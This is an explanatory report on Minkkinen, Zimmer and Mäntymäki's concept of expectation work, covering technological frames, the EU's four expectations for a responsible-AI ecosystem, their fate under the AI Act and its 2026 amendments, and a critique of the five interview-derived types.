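# Matti Mäntymäki and colleagues on expectation work and building a responsible-AI ecosystem

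## What is expectation work, and why study it in responsible AI?

Expectation work is purposeful action by people or organisations to create and negotiate expectations about the future. Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki (2023) proposed the concept in *Co-Shaping an Ecosystem for Responsible AI* to explain how a network of organisations concerned with responsible AI begins to form. When they wrote, such a network barely existed in Europe, and they could study little except plans for it and opinions about it. They argue that people first shape the network by saying what it will be. People do this in five ways. They repeat the expectations they have heard, work out what those expectations mean in practice, add to them, question whether they are consistent, or confront them with real-world problems.

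The study appeared online in 2022 and in volume 25 of the journal Information Systems Frontiers in 2023. Matti Minkkinen, the first author, researches information systems at the University of Turku in Finland but has a doctorate in futures studies, and his university page lists scenarios and the ethics of futures research among his areas of expertise. Markus Philipp Zimmer was a postdoctoral researcher at Leuphana University Lüneburg in Germany who had also worked in consulting for software companies and car manufacturers. Matti Mäntymäki, an associate professor at Turku, was the corresponding author and led AIGA (Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing), the Finnish project that included the research. Business Finland, a public funding agency, paid for the work.

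The three authors asked what the EU expects of a network for responsible AI, and how experts adopt and reshape those expectations. They read five EU documents from 2018 to 2020 to answer the first question, and interviewed 15 technology developers, researchers and consultants to answer the second. They picked the EU because it had led the world in data protection law, and because many other regions were still working out how to govern AI and might learn from its experience.

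### Why responsible AI needs a network

Responsible AI means designing, implementing and using AI in line with ethical and social norms such as fairness and explainability (roughly, whether anyone can say why a system reached a decision). Minkkinen and colleagues say it is needed because AI systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so they can pick up biases from the data, be hard to inspect and harm the people they are used on. By 2022 there were plenty of ethical principles meant to prevent these problems, but putting the principles into practice was proving harder than writing them.

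Mäntymäki and colleagues argue that the effects of AI cross organisational boundaries, and that governing it takes many actors, both inside organisations and in society at large. Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants. The vendor may have trained it on another company's data, and an outside auditor may be the only party with the skill to test it for bias. The bank cannot make the system fair alone, since it controls neither the data nor the design. A regulator can demand fairness, but someone still has to decide what fairness means for a loan, choose a test and run it. In the authors' view, collaborative networks have to connect regulation and abstract principles with the daily practice of companies.

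They draw this conclusion from earlier research on AI governance and do not test it with their own data. One could object that if the law held the bank liable for unfair decisions, the bank would write the right clauses into its vendor contract, and no wider network would be needed. This objection is weaker where nobody has settled what the clauses should require, which was largely the case in 2022.

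Mäntymäki and colleagues describe responsible AI as an ecosystem, meaning a network of different actors organised around something of value they produce together, partly coordinated but run by no single actor. Management scholars use the word in several senses. In information systems research, it usually refers to a platform ecosystem with a large technology company at its centre, such as a phone maker's app store. In responsible AI, large technology companies may run parts of the landscape and EU bodies may aspire to run more of it, but no firm or public organisation runs all of it.

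For this reason, Minkkinen and colleagues chose a looser type from the literature, the multi-actor network, whose members are of different kinds and follow different logics. In the European case, the members include AI developers, technology providers, platform companies, organisations that use AI and individual users. Such a network still needs something to unite it before it counts as an ecosystem. The researchers propose that a shared value proposition does this, and that it comes from the technology itself, as the members use responsible AI to produce something of economic or social worth.

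Mäntymäki and colleagues' case for calling the network an ecosystem is somewhat circular, because one of their reasons is that the EU wants one. In 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote of building an "ecosystem of trust". Wanting an ecosystem is poor evidence that one exists, and the researchers themselves describe it as embryonic. They use this to support their approach, since if the network's direction is still open, strategies and plans are a sensible place to look for the forces that shape it. They did not map which organisations actually work with which.

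### Two views of the same software

Mäntymäki and colleagues use a concept from research on office computing, the technological frame, to describe what people believe about a technology before it has settled down. Orlikowski and Gash (1993), in *Technological Frames*, a working paper that became a journal article the following year, defined a frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge about a technology that a group shares. People have to make sense of a technology before they can use it, and their understanding guides what they do with it, though they mostly do not notice that they hold a frame.

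The main evidence comes from a consulting firm, called Alpha in the paper, with more than 10,000 employees. In 1991 one of the two researchers spent five months studying the introduction of Lotus Notes in one of the firm's large offices. Notes was early groupware, or software for teams, that combined email with shared databases and online discussions. The researcher conducted more than ninety interviews, about a third with technologists and the rest with consultants and administrators, and observed training classes and people at work.

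Alpha's technologists and consultants had very different ideas of what Notes was. The chief information officer tried it for two days and decided that it would transform how the firm shared knowledge and served clients. The technologists bought thousands of copies and installed them at about an office a week, without a pilot. They kept training to a minimum because they assumed clever people would find their own uses for the software, and they measured success by the number of users and servers. Many consultants had only a vague idea of what Notes was. One asked, "Is it a new version of 1-2-3?", meaning the spreadsheet. Others thought it was a larger kind of email. The consultants wanted to know whether it would bring in fees or clients, and they worried about who might read, misuse or even subpoena what they put into a shared database. In the first months, most of them used Notes for messages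 and files, if they used it at all, and hardly ever to share expertise, which was why the firm had bought it.

Orlikowski and Gash call this a case of incongruent frames. Groups have congruent frames when they think about the technology in similar categories and hold similar views within them. Their frames are incongruent when they differ in an important expectation, assumption or piece of knowledge. Alpha's technologists and consultants differed about what Notes was, why the firm had bought it and how people would use it day to day.

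How much the frames explain is debatable. Alpha either promoted its consultants or dismissed them, and they worked to tight project schedules, so learning new software took time away from client work. A consultant who understood Notes perfectly might still have chosen not to use it. Orlikowski and Gash accept that rewards and careers matter, and offer frames as a complement to those explanations. They also observed only the first months of use. Still, some of their findings are hard to explain by incentives, such as a consultant mistaking groupware for a spreadsheet.

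Orlikowski and Gash expected incongruence to cause conflict and difficulty. Minkkinen and colleagues see it less negatively, partly because later research on frames had found that ambiguity and disagreement can also help organisations innovate and adapt. In their study, a person who disagrees with the EU's picture of responsible AI may improve it.

They also had to extend the concept of a frame, which originally concerned a technology inside one organisation, to cover a whole ecosystem. To do this, they combined it with a scheme that van Merkerk and Robinson had used in 2006 to study how a new technological field emerges. The combined version sorts expectations into those about the technology and its economic and ethical effects, those about the strategy for building an ecosystem around it, and those about who will belong to the network and how they will connect. Alpha's frames were largely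 tacit, so the researcher had to infer them from interviews and observation. The EU's frame, as Mäntymäki and colleagues reconstruct it, is a set of public statements by officials and appointed experts. These are much easier to study than tacit beliefs, but they are closer to persuasion, and officials may not privately believe everything they publish.

### Expectations that act before anyone can check them

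Minkkinen and colleagues define an expectation as an actor's picture of a future state of the world and of how actions lead to it. They take the definition from the sociologist Jens Beckert, whose book *Imagined Futures* (2016) is about expectations in capitalist economies. They combine his work with the sociology of expectations, a line of research on technology that Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) outlined in their editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. According to the review article *Back to the Future*, the sociology of expectations emerged close to science and technology studies, while economic sociologists developed their own interest in imagined futures, particularly in work on finance.

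Both treat expectations as performative, meaning that expectations help produce the future they describe by influencing what people do. This matters most when nobody can yet check whether an expectation is correct. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that many ventures in science and technology depend on promise for their momentum, above all before a product reaches the market, when its usefulness is unproven and the venture must keep its investors. Carrigan (2019), summarizing Beckert's argument in *The consequences of our expectations*, writes that such expectations coordinate people by giving them a common focus and affect which actions take place.

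Suppose officials announce that AI systems will one day have to pass an outside audit. A consultancy hires people who can do audits, a university starts a course, and a software company begins to keep the records an auditor would need. All of them have spent money preparing for a rule that does not exist. If enough organizations do this, the rule becomes easier to adopt because there are now auditors to carry it out. If the officials drop the plan, the organizations have still spent the money. Performative expectations can therefore have effects without coming true, as long as they are credible enough for people to act on them.

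### From frames to expectation work

Minkkinen and colleagues developed their concept during the analysis. They started with the expectations in the EU documents, but found that neither the literature on responsible AI nor the sociology of expectations offered a way to theorise how people state, adopt and alter expectations about a new technology and the network around it. The literature on frames filled part of the gap, since a frame already contains expectations.

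Following Beckert, Mäntymäki and colleagues argue that if expectations influence decisions, people have an interest in spreading those that favour the decisions they want. But an expectation in a strategy document has no influence until other people act on it, and those people may accept it, adapt it to their purposes or reject it. Creating expectations and getting them adopted therefore takes deliberate effort. Mäntymäki and colleagues call this effort expectation work, and define it as the purposive action of individuals, groups or organisations in creating and negotiating expectations. Because expectations are part of a frame, anyone who changes the expectations also changes the frame.

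This gives frames a different role than they had at Alpha, where each group had a frame, largely without knowing it, and the frames conflicted. In the newer study, people shape frames deliberately, and publishing a frame opens a negotiation. Mäntymäki and colleagues put as much weight on how others respond to a frame as on how it was first stated. They divide the responses into congruent expectation work, which accepts the frame and repeats, applies or extends it, and incongruent expectation work, which departs from it. They also call the process reflexive, because the people arguing about what the ecosystem should become are members of it.

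Because the definition requires expectation work to be "purposive", it excludes a person who merely holds an expectation, and arguably also one who voices it only because somebody asked. A lobbyist who tells a committee that ethical rules will help European firms compete is plainly doing expectation work. An expert who makes the same remark to an interviewer may or may not be, depending on what the expert is trying to achieve, which a transcript may not reveal.

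### How new is the idea?

Much of expectation work is older than the term. Orlikowski and Gash had already advised managers to bring the frames of different groups into the open, discuss and negotiate them, and change them where necessary. They cite a school principal who realised that teachers felt threatened by the arrival of microcomputers and won them over by presenting the machines as a modest addition to the curriculum. The principal was deliberately changing what the teachers expected, so the case would be hard to exclude from the definition of expectation work. But Orlikowski and Gash were concerned with a single organisation, where someone in charge of a change tries to bring the others into line. In the European case nobody is in charge, and those on the receiving end do much of the shaping of expectations.

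Expectation work overlaps even more with strategic framing, the term scholars use for purposeful efforts to persuade others to see a technology in a certain way. Minkkinen and colleagues say their concept elaborates on strategic framing. It mostly narrows the idea, because a frame also contains assumptions and knowledge about the present, while expectation work deals only with pictures of the future. That focus suits an ecosystem that is still mostly a plan. It would be less useful at Alpha, where much of the trouble was that people did not know what the software they already had could do.

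Minkkinen and colleagues do not cite two related works from 2015. *Anticipation Work* (Steinhardt and Jackson, 2015), presented at a conference on how people cooperate through computers, named the work of cultivating vision in collective practice. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) offered a framework for studying anticipation in science and technology as something people do, and stressed the performative effect of expectations in forming new technical fields. The idea that shared visions of the future take effort, and that researchers can study that effort, was therefore in print under a very similar label at least seven years before the article by Minkkinen and colleagues.

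Orlikowski and Gash used "congruence" to describe a relation between the frames of two groups, which a researcher could establish by comparing them. Minkkinen and colleagues' contribution is to apply the term to what a person does in response to a frame that somebody else has published. They can then ask whether any statement about responsible AI accepts the EU's picture or departs from it, and how. For example, two critics might both doubt that ethics will be profitable, one because the idea of ethical software is unclear and the other because commercial interests usually win. They would look the same in a simple comparison of frames, but the new scheme treats their responses as different, and the EU would have to answer them differently.

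## What did the EU expect of a responsible-AI ecosystem, and what became of it?

Minkkinen and colleagues had to establish the EU's picture of responsible AI before they could tell whether an expert accepted it or departed from it. They took it from five documents that appeared after 25 European countries signed a declaration on AI cooperation in April 2018. The European Commission wrote four of them. The fifth, the 2019 ethics guidelines, came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 experts appointed by the Commission.

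| Document | Year | What was new in it |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* | 2018 | The first plan for an ethical and legal framework for AI |
| *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* | 2018 | The first AI plan to coordinate efforts across the EU |
| *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* | 2019 | The term "trustworthy AI" in EU policy, with principles and requirements |
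| *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* | 2019 | Next steps in the strategy, including international cooperation |
| *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* | 2020 | The paired goals of an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust" |

The three authors selected documents using three criteria. A document had to be an official EU text specifically about responsible AI. It had to be seminal, meaning that it stated long-term objectives or introduced a topic for the first time. It also had to have resonated with researchers and practitioners, since people are unlikely to respond to a strategy they haven't heard of. As evidence of resonance, the authors cite scholars of EU policy who had discussed each document, but this doesn't show whether companies had read any of them.

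The same team had already analysed these five documents in a conference paper, *Towards ecosystems for responsible AI* (Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki, 2021). They gave no selection criteria there, so the later criteria may partly justify a choice they had already made. The choice was sensible for the period, although it leaves out the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, before either paper.

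### From a sentence to an expectation

Mäntymäki and colleagues began by coding single sentences. In the 2020 white paper, for example, the Commission wrote that the EU "will continue to cooperate with like-minded countries" and with global players, on the basis of EU rules and values. The researchers coded this sentence as "value-based cooperation", which stays close to the original wording. They then grouped such codes into broader expectations, and they discuss this code under the expectation that Europe will lead the world in responsible AI.

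That last step takes some interpretation, because a promise to cooperate is not obviously a claim to lead. Another reader might have made cooperation a separate expectation. Minkkinen analysed the documents and discussed the codes with the other two authors, whereas Minkkinen and Zimmer coded the interviews independently before comparing results.

Mäntymäki and colleagues merged two older schemes to sort the expectations. Orlikowski and Gash divided a technological frame into the nature of the technology (what people take it to be), technology strategy (why they think their organisation adopted it) and technology-in-use (how they think people will use it day to day). Van Merkerk and Robinson studied lab-on-a-chip devices, which shrink laboratory tests onto a chip, while the field was still forming. They distinguished expectations about who and what would make up the field, agendas that set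 its priorities, and beliefs about its networks.

The authors named the three parts of the merged framework the "nature of the sociotechnical system" (the technology and its effects), "ecosystem agendas" (strategy and priorities) and "network building" (the members and their links).

The merged framework nearly leaves out technology-in-use. At Alpha, the consulting firm that Orlikowski and Gash wrote about, the trouble appeared in daily use. The framework suits the EU documents because they contain little about daily use, but it would be a poor guide to whether responsible AI works inside a company.

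In the 2021 paper, Minkkinen and colleagues had sorted the documents differently. They used sociotechnical systems, agendas and networks as three columns, and crossed them with the political scientist Vivien Schmidt's distinction between cognitive ideas, which define problems and offer solutions, and normative ideas, which connect a policy to ideals and norms. They classed the theme of trust as cognitive and the other three themes as normative. They likened the result to a hero narrative, in which AI has great potential but needs taming, Europe finds the way to tame it in its own values, and then carries its approach to the rest of the world. In the later article they kept the four themes and most of the storyline, dropped the hero comparison and Schmidt's distinction, and added technological frames and the interviews.

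Dropping Schmidt's distinction was a loss, because the distinction can help readers separate beliefs that evidence could overturn from ideals that it could not. Even in 2021, Mäntymäki and colleagues did not use it quite that way. They classed the idea that ethics helps companies compete as normative because EU officials tied it to shared values, but it is also a prediction about what customers will buy, and it could turn out to be wrong.

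### The four expectations

The first expectation is that trust is the foundation of responsible AI. Clear rules, outside auditors, explainable systems and careful handling of data should lead people to trust AI, and trust should lead them to adopt it. Only wide adoption would bring the economic and social benefits. In its 2018 coordinated plan, the Commission called for "the broadest possible uptake of AI in the economy", especially by start-ups and smaller firms. It described the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an "anchor of trust".

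The second is that ethics and competitiveness support each other. "Ethical AI is a win-win proposition", the Commission wrote in 2019. It argued that respect for fundamental rights is essential in itself, and also wins public acceptance and gives European companies a brand known for ethical and secure products. The expert group called this "responsible competitiveness". The Commission worried at the time that Europe was falling behind in private AI investment, and an ethical policy that openly made companies less competitive would have been harder to defend.

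The first two expectations concern the nature of the sociotechnical system. The third, a European approach based on values, belongs to the ecosystem agenda. These values include human dignity, privacy, democracy and the rule of law. A common approach also had a practical motive, which was to keep member states from each writing their own rules. The Commission also hoped that the values would serve as a "trademark for Europe and its industry".

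The fourth expectation, under network building, is that Europe will be a global leader in responsible AI. In the white paper, the Commission called Europe "well positioned to exercise global leadership in building alliances around shared values". It expected European rules to set the global standard and planned to work through bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD. Minkkinen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argued that regions may need different rules in some areas, and that a mix of competition and cooperation between regulators might be better than one worldwide standard.

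Minkkinen and colleagues describe these expectations as layers. Trust, ethics and the potential of AI give people a shared basis for acting. The European approach turns that basis into a project with a direction and a geographical boundary. Leadership is the last layer because Europe needs a distinctive approach before it can export one.

The top layer may depend less on the bottom one than this suggests. A software company outside Europe that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, whether or not ethics helps European companies compete. The EU could therefore lead the world in regulation even if the "win-win" claim is false.

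Kerr, Barry and Kelleher (2020) independently found similar expectations and were less impressed by them. *Social Expectations of AI and the Performativity of Ethics* examined 41 documents on AI research and policy from the Commission and from organisations in the UK and Ireland. They found that by 2016 official and professional bodies were responding to public worries about AI with ethical guidelines based on European values, though most of the guidelines offered little operational detail. Kerr and colleagues used the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's distinction between "generic" performativity, where people adopt an idea's language without changing what they do, and "effective" performativity, where the idea makes a difference in practice. They concluded that the performativity of "ethical AI" was still generic, and that the idea served to reassure investors, governments and users.

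### Does the "win-win" claim hide a conflict?

Veale made a related criticism in a 2020 article on the expert group's policy recommendations. According to Minkkinen and colleagues, Veale argued that treating ethics and competitiveness as complementary can obscure conflicts and questions of power. For example, when an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the applicants have no say. Testing the software for bias would protect them at the vendor's expense, but they are not customers of either company, so neither has much commercial reason to run the test.

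The authors accept that the "win-win" claim is open to question, but reply that trust is widely recognised as important and has economic value, so it could link ethical and economic concerns. This argument works best where the people affected can walk away, as when a consumer chooses between two health apps, but job applicants usually cannot. A company also profits from being trusted whether or not it deserves to be. The reply shows that ethics and profit sometimes coincide, which is consistent with Veale's objection, but it doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict.

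### What became of the expectations by December 2026?

The latest document Minkkinen and colleagues analysed was the 2020 white paper. The comparison below of their four expectations with later EU law and policy is this report's own, and they might read the evidence differently.

The EU's main rules for AI are in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). An EU law opens with recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties of their own, followed by the binding articles. All four expectations appear in the recitals. *Recital 8*, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes "a European ecosystem of public and private actors" that creates AI in line with EU values. It pairs the uptake of AI with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and it supports the EU's aim of being a global leader in "secure, trustworthy and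 ethical AI".

The articles turned parts of this into duties, and the EU postponed many of those duties before they applied. In 2025 the European Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, which committed it to implementing the Act in a simple, innovation-friendly way. That November it proposed simplifying and delaying parts of the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), members approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

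The expectation of **trust** led to the most law and the most delay. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants. They cover data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness, which is close to the list of things the Commission had expected to create trust. Outside auditors have a smaller role than the early documents might have suggested. Among high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body, so a company that sells credit-scoring software, for example, checks its own compliance.

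The 2026 regulation moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, so the delay allows more systems to qualify for this exemption.

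Two smaller duties survived in lighter form. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to shift this duty to itself and the member states, but Parliament and the Council left it with companies, which now have to "support the development" of AI literacy without guaranteeing any particular level. The Commission also proposed to stop requiring providers to register a system in a public database if it is used in a high-risk area but they decide it is not high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept this requirement but shortened the registration form.

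The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act relies on. The EU had rules before it had the network to carry them out, which fits Minkkinen and colleagues' argument that something has to connect regulation with the daily practice of companies. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, the Council also places the change within a wider campaign to cut regulation, which followed reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's single market and competitiveness.

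Opinions differ on how much these changes weakened the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give the EU more time. Most of the high-risk requirements remain in the law, but a rejected loan applicant cannot rely on them until they apply.

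Official statements still link ethics with competitiveness, but the claim is now weaker than "win-win". In 2019 the Commission expected ethics to give companies an advantage. In 2025 it estimated that lighter rules would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs, and presented this as a gain for competitiveness. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council when it adopted the law, welcomed "a more competitive European Union" and said that technological progress and the protection of fundamental values must go "hand in hand". The newer claim implies that ethical rules can hold companies back, but that lawmakers can reduce the cost without reducing the protection.

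The European Commission did not test that claim in a formal impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. Veale's objection has some force here. Applicants ranked by hiring software must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections, and the vendor can put off paying for them until then.

**The European value-based approach** is the most firmly established in law. Since February 2025 the Act has banned eight practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page now lists a ninth ban, which takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The 2026 regulation that added this ban also delayed the high-risk rules, which are more expensive to comply with. The ninth ban protects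 human dignity, but governments far from Europe would support it too, so it is weak evidence of a distinctly European path.

The common approach has loosened slightly. Machinery that contains AI now falls mainly under the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add safety requirements for AI to that law, and these must give a consistent level of protection.

**Global leadership** is the expectation officials have repeated most freely, perhaps because no legal provision can bring it about. The 2024 recital refers to leadership in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI, while the European Commission's 2025 proposal refers to policies "to make the EU a global leader in AI" and lists the uptake of trustworthy AI as a further aim. This is weak evidence of a change of policy, since it is one phrase in an explanatory text and the Commission had wanted faster adoption since 2018. Still, leading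 in AI generally requires investment and strong companies, and the Commission already saw Europe falling behind on investment in 2018. To lead in responsible AI, the EU needs other countries to take up its approach, but it cannot show them how its rules for most high-risk systems work in practice until the end of 2027.

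## What are the five types, and how strong is the evidence for them?

Minkkinen and colleagues derived the five types of expectation work from interviews with 15 experts on responsible AI. Eight were researchers, some of whom also worked as advisers or practitioners. Three developed AI systems, three were consultants, and one was a legal expert at an employers' association. Five were in Finland, four in Germany, three in the UK, and one each in the US, Switzerland and Canada. So although the research was part of AIGA, a Finnish project, it is not a study of Finnish companies or the project's members.

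The researchers looked for experts in their own networks, AI communities, research institutes, social media and the author lists of papers on responsible AI, and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviews lasted 36 to 90 minutes, with an average of an hour. They covered the benefits of responsible AI and the roadblocks to it, then the actors and activities in an emerging ecosystem. The interviewers waited to see whether the experts would bring up the EU's four expectations unprompted, and did not correct anyone whose view differed from the EU's.

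This avoided suggesting answers to the experts, but the choice of topics still influenced what they said. An expert asked about roadblocks will probably name practical obstacles, and the authors classify many such answers as rooting. A question about activities invites proposals, which often count as translating, so it is not surprising that both types turned up.

Minkkinen and Zimmer separately coded the transcripts against the four expectations and compared their codes. The authors then went back to the statements that matched an expectation, asked how each one related to it, and arrived at the five types. They did not report how often the two coders agreed.

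Mäntymäki and colleagues stopped at 15 interviews because few new insights were appearing, which they call theoretical saturation. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) reviewed the guidance in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* and found that about nine interviews are enough for theme saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes. Theoretical saturation, which also requires researchers to develop their categories fully, takes 20 to 30 interviews or more.

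A varied sample probably needs more interviews than a uniform one. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of health research, Guest, Bunce and Johnson reached saturation of themes by the twelfth of 60 interviews, but their interviewees were fairly alike and their aims were narrow. Minkkinen and colleagues interviewed people in several occupations and six countries. Their fifteen interviews are probably enough to show that the five types occur, but not to rule out a sixth.

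### The five types

Three types are congruent, meaning the speaker accepts the EU's picture of responsible AI. One of these, reproducing, is repeating an expectation without adding much to it or questioning it. For example, a Finnish expert on AI ecosystems said that "responsibility and trust are connected with each other", much as the European Commission had. Mäntymäki and colleagues think repetition strengthens a frame, but they liken reproducing to a closed system because no new ideas enter.

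Translating is working out what an expectation would mean in practice. For example, one researcher wanted "some kind of a professional association" to look after the qualifications and ethics of AI auditors.

Extending means adding a new element to the vision. For example, a data economy researcher imagined "competition over various governance models", in which people could commit to one of them in a particular area of their lives.

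The other two types are incongruent, meaning the speaker departs from the EU's picture. One of them, scrutinizing, means testing whether an expectation is coherent and credible. A British specialist in AI auditing said "it's almost meaningless to say, oh a system must be fair", because such principles were too ambiguous to put into practice.

Rooting means confronting an expectation with problems the speaker sees in the real world. For example, a German developer thought responsible AI might be "bad for business good for society" and was unsure whether companies would eventually gain from a better society.

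Scrutinizing can strengthen an expectation if somebody then fixes the problems it exposes. Minkkinen and colleagues consider rooting more sympathetic than scrutinizing, since the speaker may want the EU's approach to succeed but thinks it has to take account of certain facts. They compare these facts to a historian's sources, which can rule out some stories but don't determine which one the historian tells.

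The types classify statements rather than people, so they don't divide the experts into supporters and critics of the EU. In the published excerpts, nine of the 15 experts appear under both congruent and incongruent types. The Swiss consultant, for instance, called the European approach "brave" but also said companies were defensive about responsible AI.

### Telling the types apart

Translating and extending both build on an expectation that the speaker accepts. The authors distinguish them by how abstract the new idea is. An association for auditors counts as translating because it is a practical step towards something the EU already wanted. Another German developer hoped that consumers' "buying decisions" would steer the ecosystem in place of a single leader. This counts as extending because it adds to the vision itself, at about the same level of abstraction as the EU documents.

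The distinction between extending and translating is harder to apply to an idea that is both new and practical. Suppose an expert proposed compulsory insurance for companies that sell high-risk AI, and the EU had never suggested it. The proposal could count as extending, because it adds to the EU's vision, or as translating, because it is a concrete measure. Mäntymäki and colleagues do not say which feature should determine the type.

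Translating and rooting both connect an expectation to the real world. In translating, the speaker starts from the expectation and works out what follows in practice, while in rooting, the speaker starts from a practical problem and uses it to challenge the expectation.

Two remarks about legal compliance show the difference between translating and rooting. Both concern the expectation that ethics and competitiveness support each other. The British auditing specialist predicted "a huge market" once EU regulation made responsible AI a compliance issue, as had happened with privacy. Mäntymäki and colleagues coded this as translating, because the specialist derives a business opportunity from the EU's plans. The Swiss consultant complained that companies "treat it as pure compliance" and always need to hear the business case. The researchers coded this as rooting, because the consultant uses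 companies' behaviour to cast doubt on the expectation.

Scrutinizing and rooting can also be hard to tell apart. In theory, scrutinizing an expectation means questioning its internal coherence, while rooting it means bringing in outside facts. But Mäntymäki and colleagues also count questioning an expectation's credibility as scrutinizing, and almost any practical obstacle makes an expectation less credible. Some of their examples of scrutinizing rest on outside facts, so another coder could reasonably have called them rooting.

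### One expectation, five responses

One expectation, that Europe will be a global leader in responsible AI, can illustrate all five types. Mäntymäki and colleagues give excerpts for four of them but none for reproducing, so the first statement here is invented.

- **Reproducing (invented):** "Europe will lead the world in responsible AI because its rules rest on shared values."
- **Translating:** The Finnish legal expert wanted to "develop universal components that can be used in building networks like these".
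- **Extending:** An AI ethicist in the US imagined one organiser for the EU, one for North America, one for South America and so on, all of whom would have to cooperate.
- **Scrutinizing:** The data economy researcher recalled that the EU had put a lot of money into earlier platform projects, often without getting what it wanted, and saw "a big possibility that the efforts will go to waste".
- **Rooting:** A German developer said that Facebook and Twitter were the central actors, since "they make the decisions what goes up and what goes down".

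The example of extending is debatable. If every region has its own organiser and they work together as equals, Europe does not lead. Mäntymäki and colleagues treat the idea as compatible with the EU's picture, and the EU documents do call for international cooperation. But someone who took "leadership" more literally would class the statement as incongruent. This uncertainty is more serious than the one between scrutinizing and rooting, because it affects whether the speaker accepts the frame at all.

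In the example of rooting, the developer was talking about who controls online content, which has little to do with whether Europe is ahead of China or the US. Other excerpts under "Europe as a global leader" concern who might coordinate the network. The authors seem to have used this label for most remarks about how the ecosystem would fit together and who would run it.

### Which expectations drew which responses?

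Minkkinen and colleagues list their excerpts by type and by the expectation they concern. The grid below gives one example for each combination they report, and a dash where they report none.

| Type | Trust as the foundation | Ethics and competitiveness support each other | European value-based approach | Europe as a global leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | People trust providers that offer responsible AI | – | Europe is brave to insist on its own values | – |
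| Translating | – | Regulation will create a market for compliance | – | Europe needs shared data and components |
| Extending | – | – | People could choose between governance models | Each world region could have an organiser |
| Scrutinizing | Some groups have never trusted their governments | – | Principles such as fairness are too vague | EU projects may waste their money |
| Rooting | – | Companies weigh clients' expectations against their own goals | – | Large platforms already make the decisions |

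Eleven of the 20 cells are filled. Leadership drew every type of response except reproduction, which the authors take as a sign that this expectation needs more work before others accept it. Trust drew only two types. The authors say that experts mostly reproduced it and a single interviewee scrutinized it.

There are other possible reasons why nobody reproduced the expectation of leadership. Six of the 15 experts were outside the EU and had less reason to repeat its ambitions. The interviewers asked who would take part in an ecosystem and what they would do, so experts could discuss the network at length without considering whether Europe would lead the world. If the category covers most remarks about the network, it will also contain many kinds of response.

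The grid shows which combinations the authors found, but not how common they were. Apart from the remark about trust, they do not report how many experts or statements belong in each cell, and they call the links "indicative rather than exhaustive". The grid therefore cannot show whether experts criticised the EU more often than they agreed with it, even though scrutinizing fills three cells and every other type fills two.

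An empty cell is also weak evidence that a combination never occurred. The cell for translating trust is empty, even though the proposal for an association of auditors is one of the authors' main examples of translating and the EU documents present auditing as a source of trust. The authors may have linked the proposal to another expectation or left it out of the list.

### Were the experts doing expectation work?

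Expectation work has to be purposive, but it is rarely clear from the interviews whether an expert had a purpose beyond giving an opinion. The researchers approached the experts with questions and did not send their answers to the EU as part of the study.

The problem is greatest for reproducing, because people can only repeat an expectation they have already encountered. An expert who links responsibility with trust may have taken the idea from the EU, from the same ethics literature that EU officials read, or from experience. In one of the paper's examples, the Finnish legal expert says that trust matters in people's finances and in companies, but doesn't mention the EU or AI in the quoted excerpt.

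Other excerpts are clearly responses to the EU. The Swiss consultant admired Europe for standing firm on its values, and a Canadian adviser mocked the size of an EU fund. The British auditing specialist called "the proposed legislation" very negative, probably meaning the AI Act proposal of April 2021. If so, the specialist was responding to a text that is not among the five documents the authors used to reconstruct the EU's frame.

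Minkkinen and colleagues reply that an interview makes people state expectations that would otherwise stay implicit. They call such statements "sites of hyperprojectivity", a term from the sociologist Ann Mische. In *Talk, Ties, and Social Times*, Mische (2025) uses it for "intentional gatherings" where people deliberate about the future, such as scenario workshops with officials, companies and activists. The participants take the stories they develop back to their organisations. A research interview also gets people to think about the future, but the only person there to persuade is the researcher. And if an expectation was implicit until the interview, the expert can hardly have been promoting it before.

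The authors also acknowledge that official documents and individual experts are different units of analysis. They justify comparing them by citing Orlikowski and Gash's idea that groups, communities and organisations can share a frame. This makes the comparison reasonable, but it does not show that these experts and the EU shared one. The authors state that they assume the experts' views can be linked to the EU's frame.

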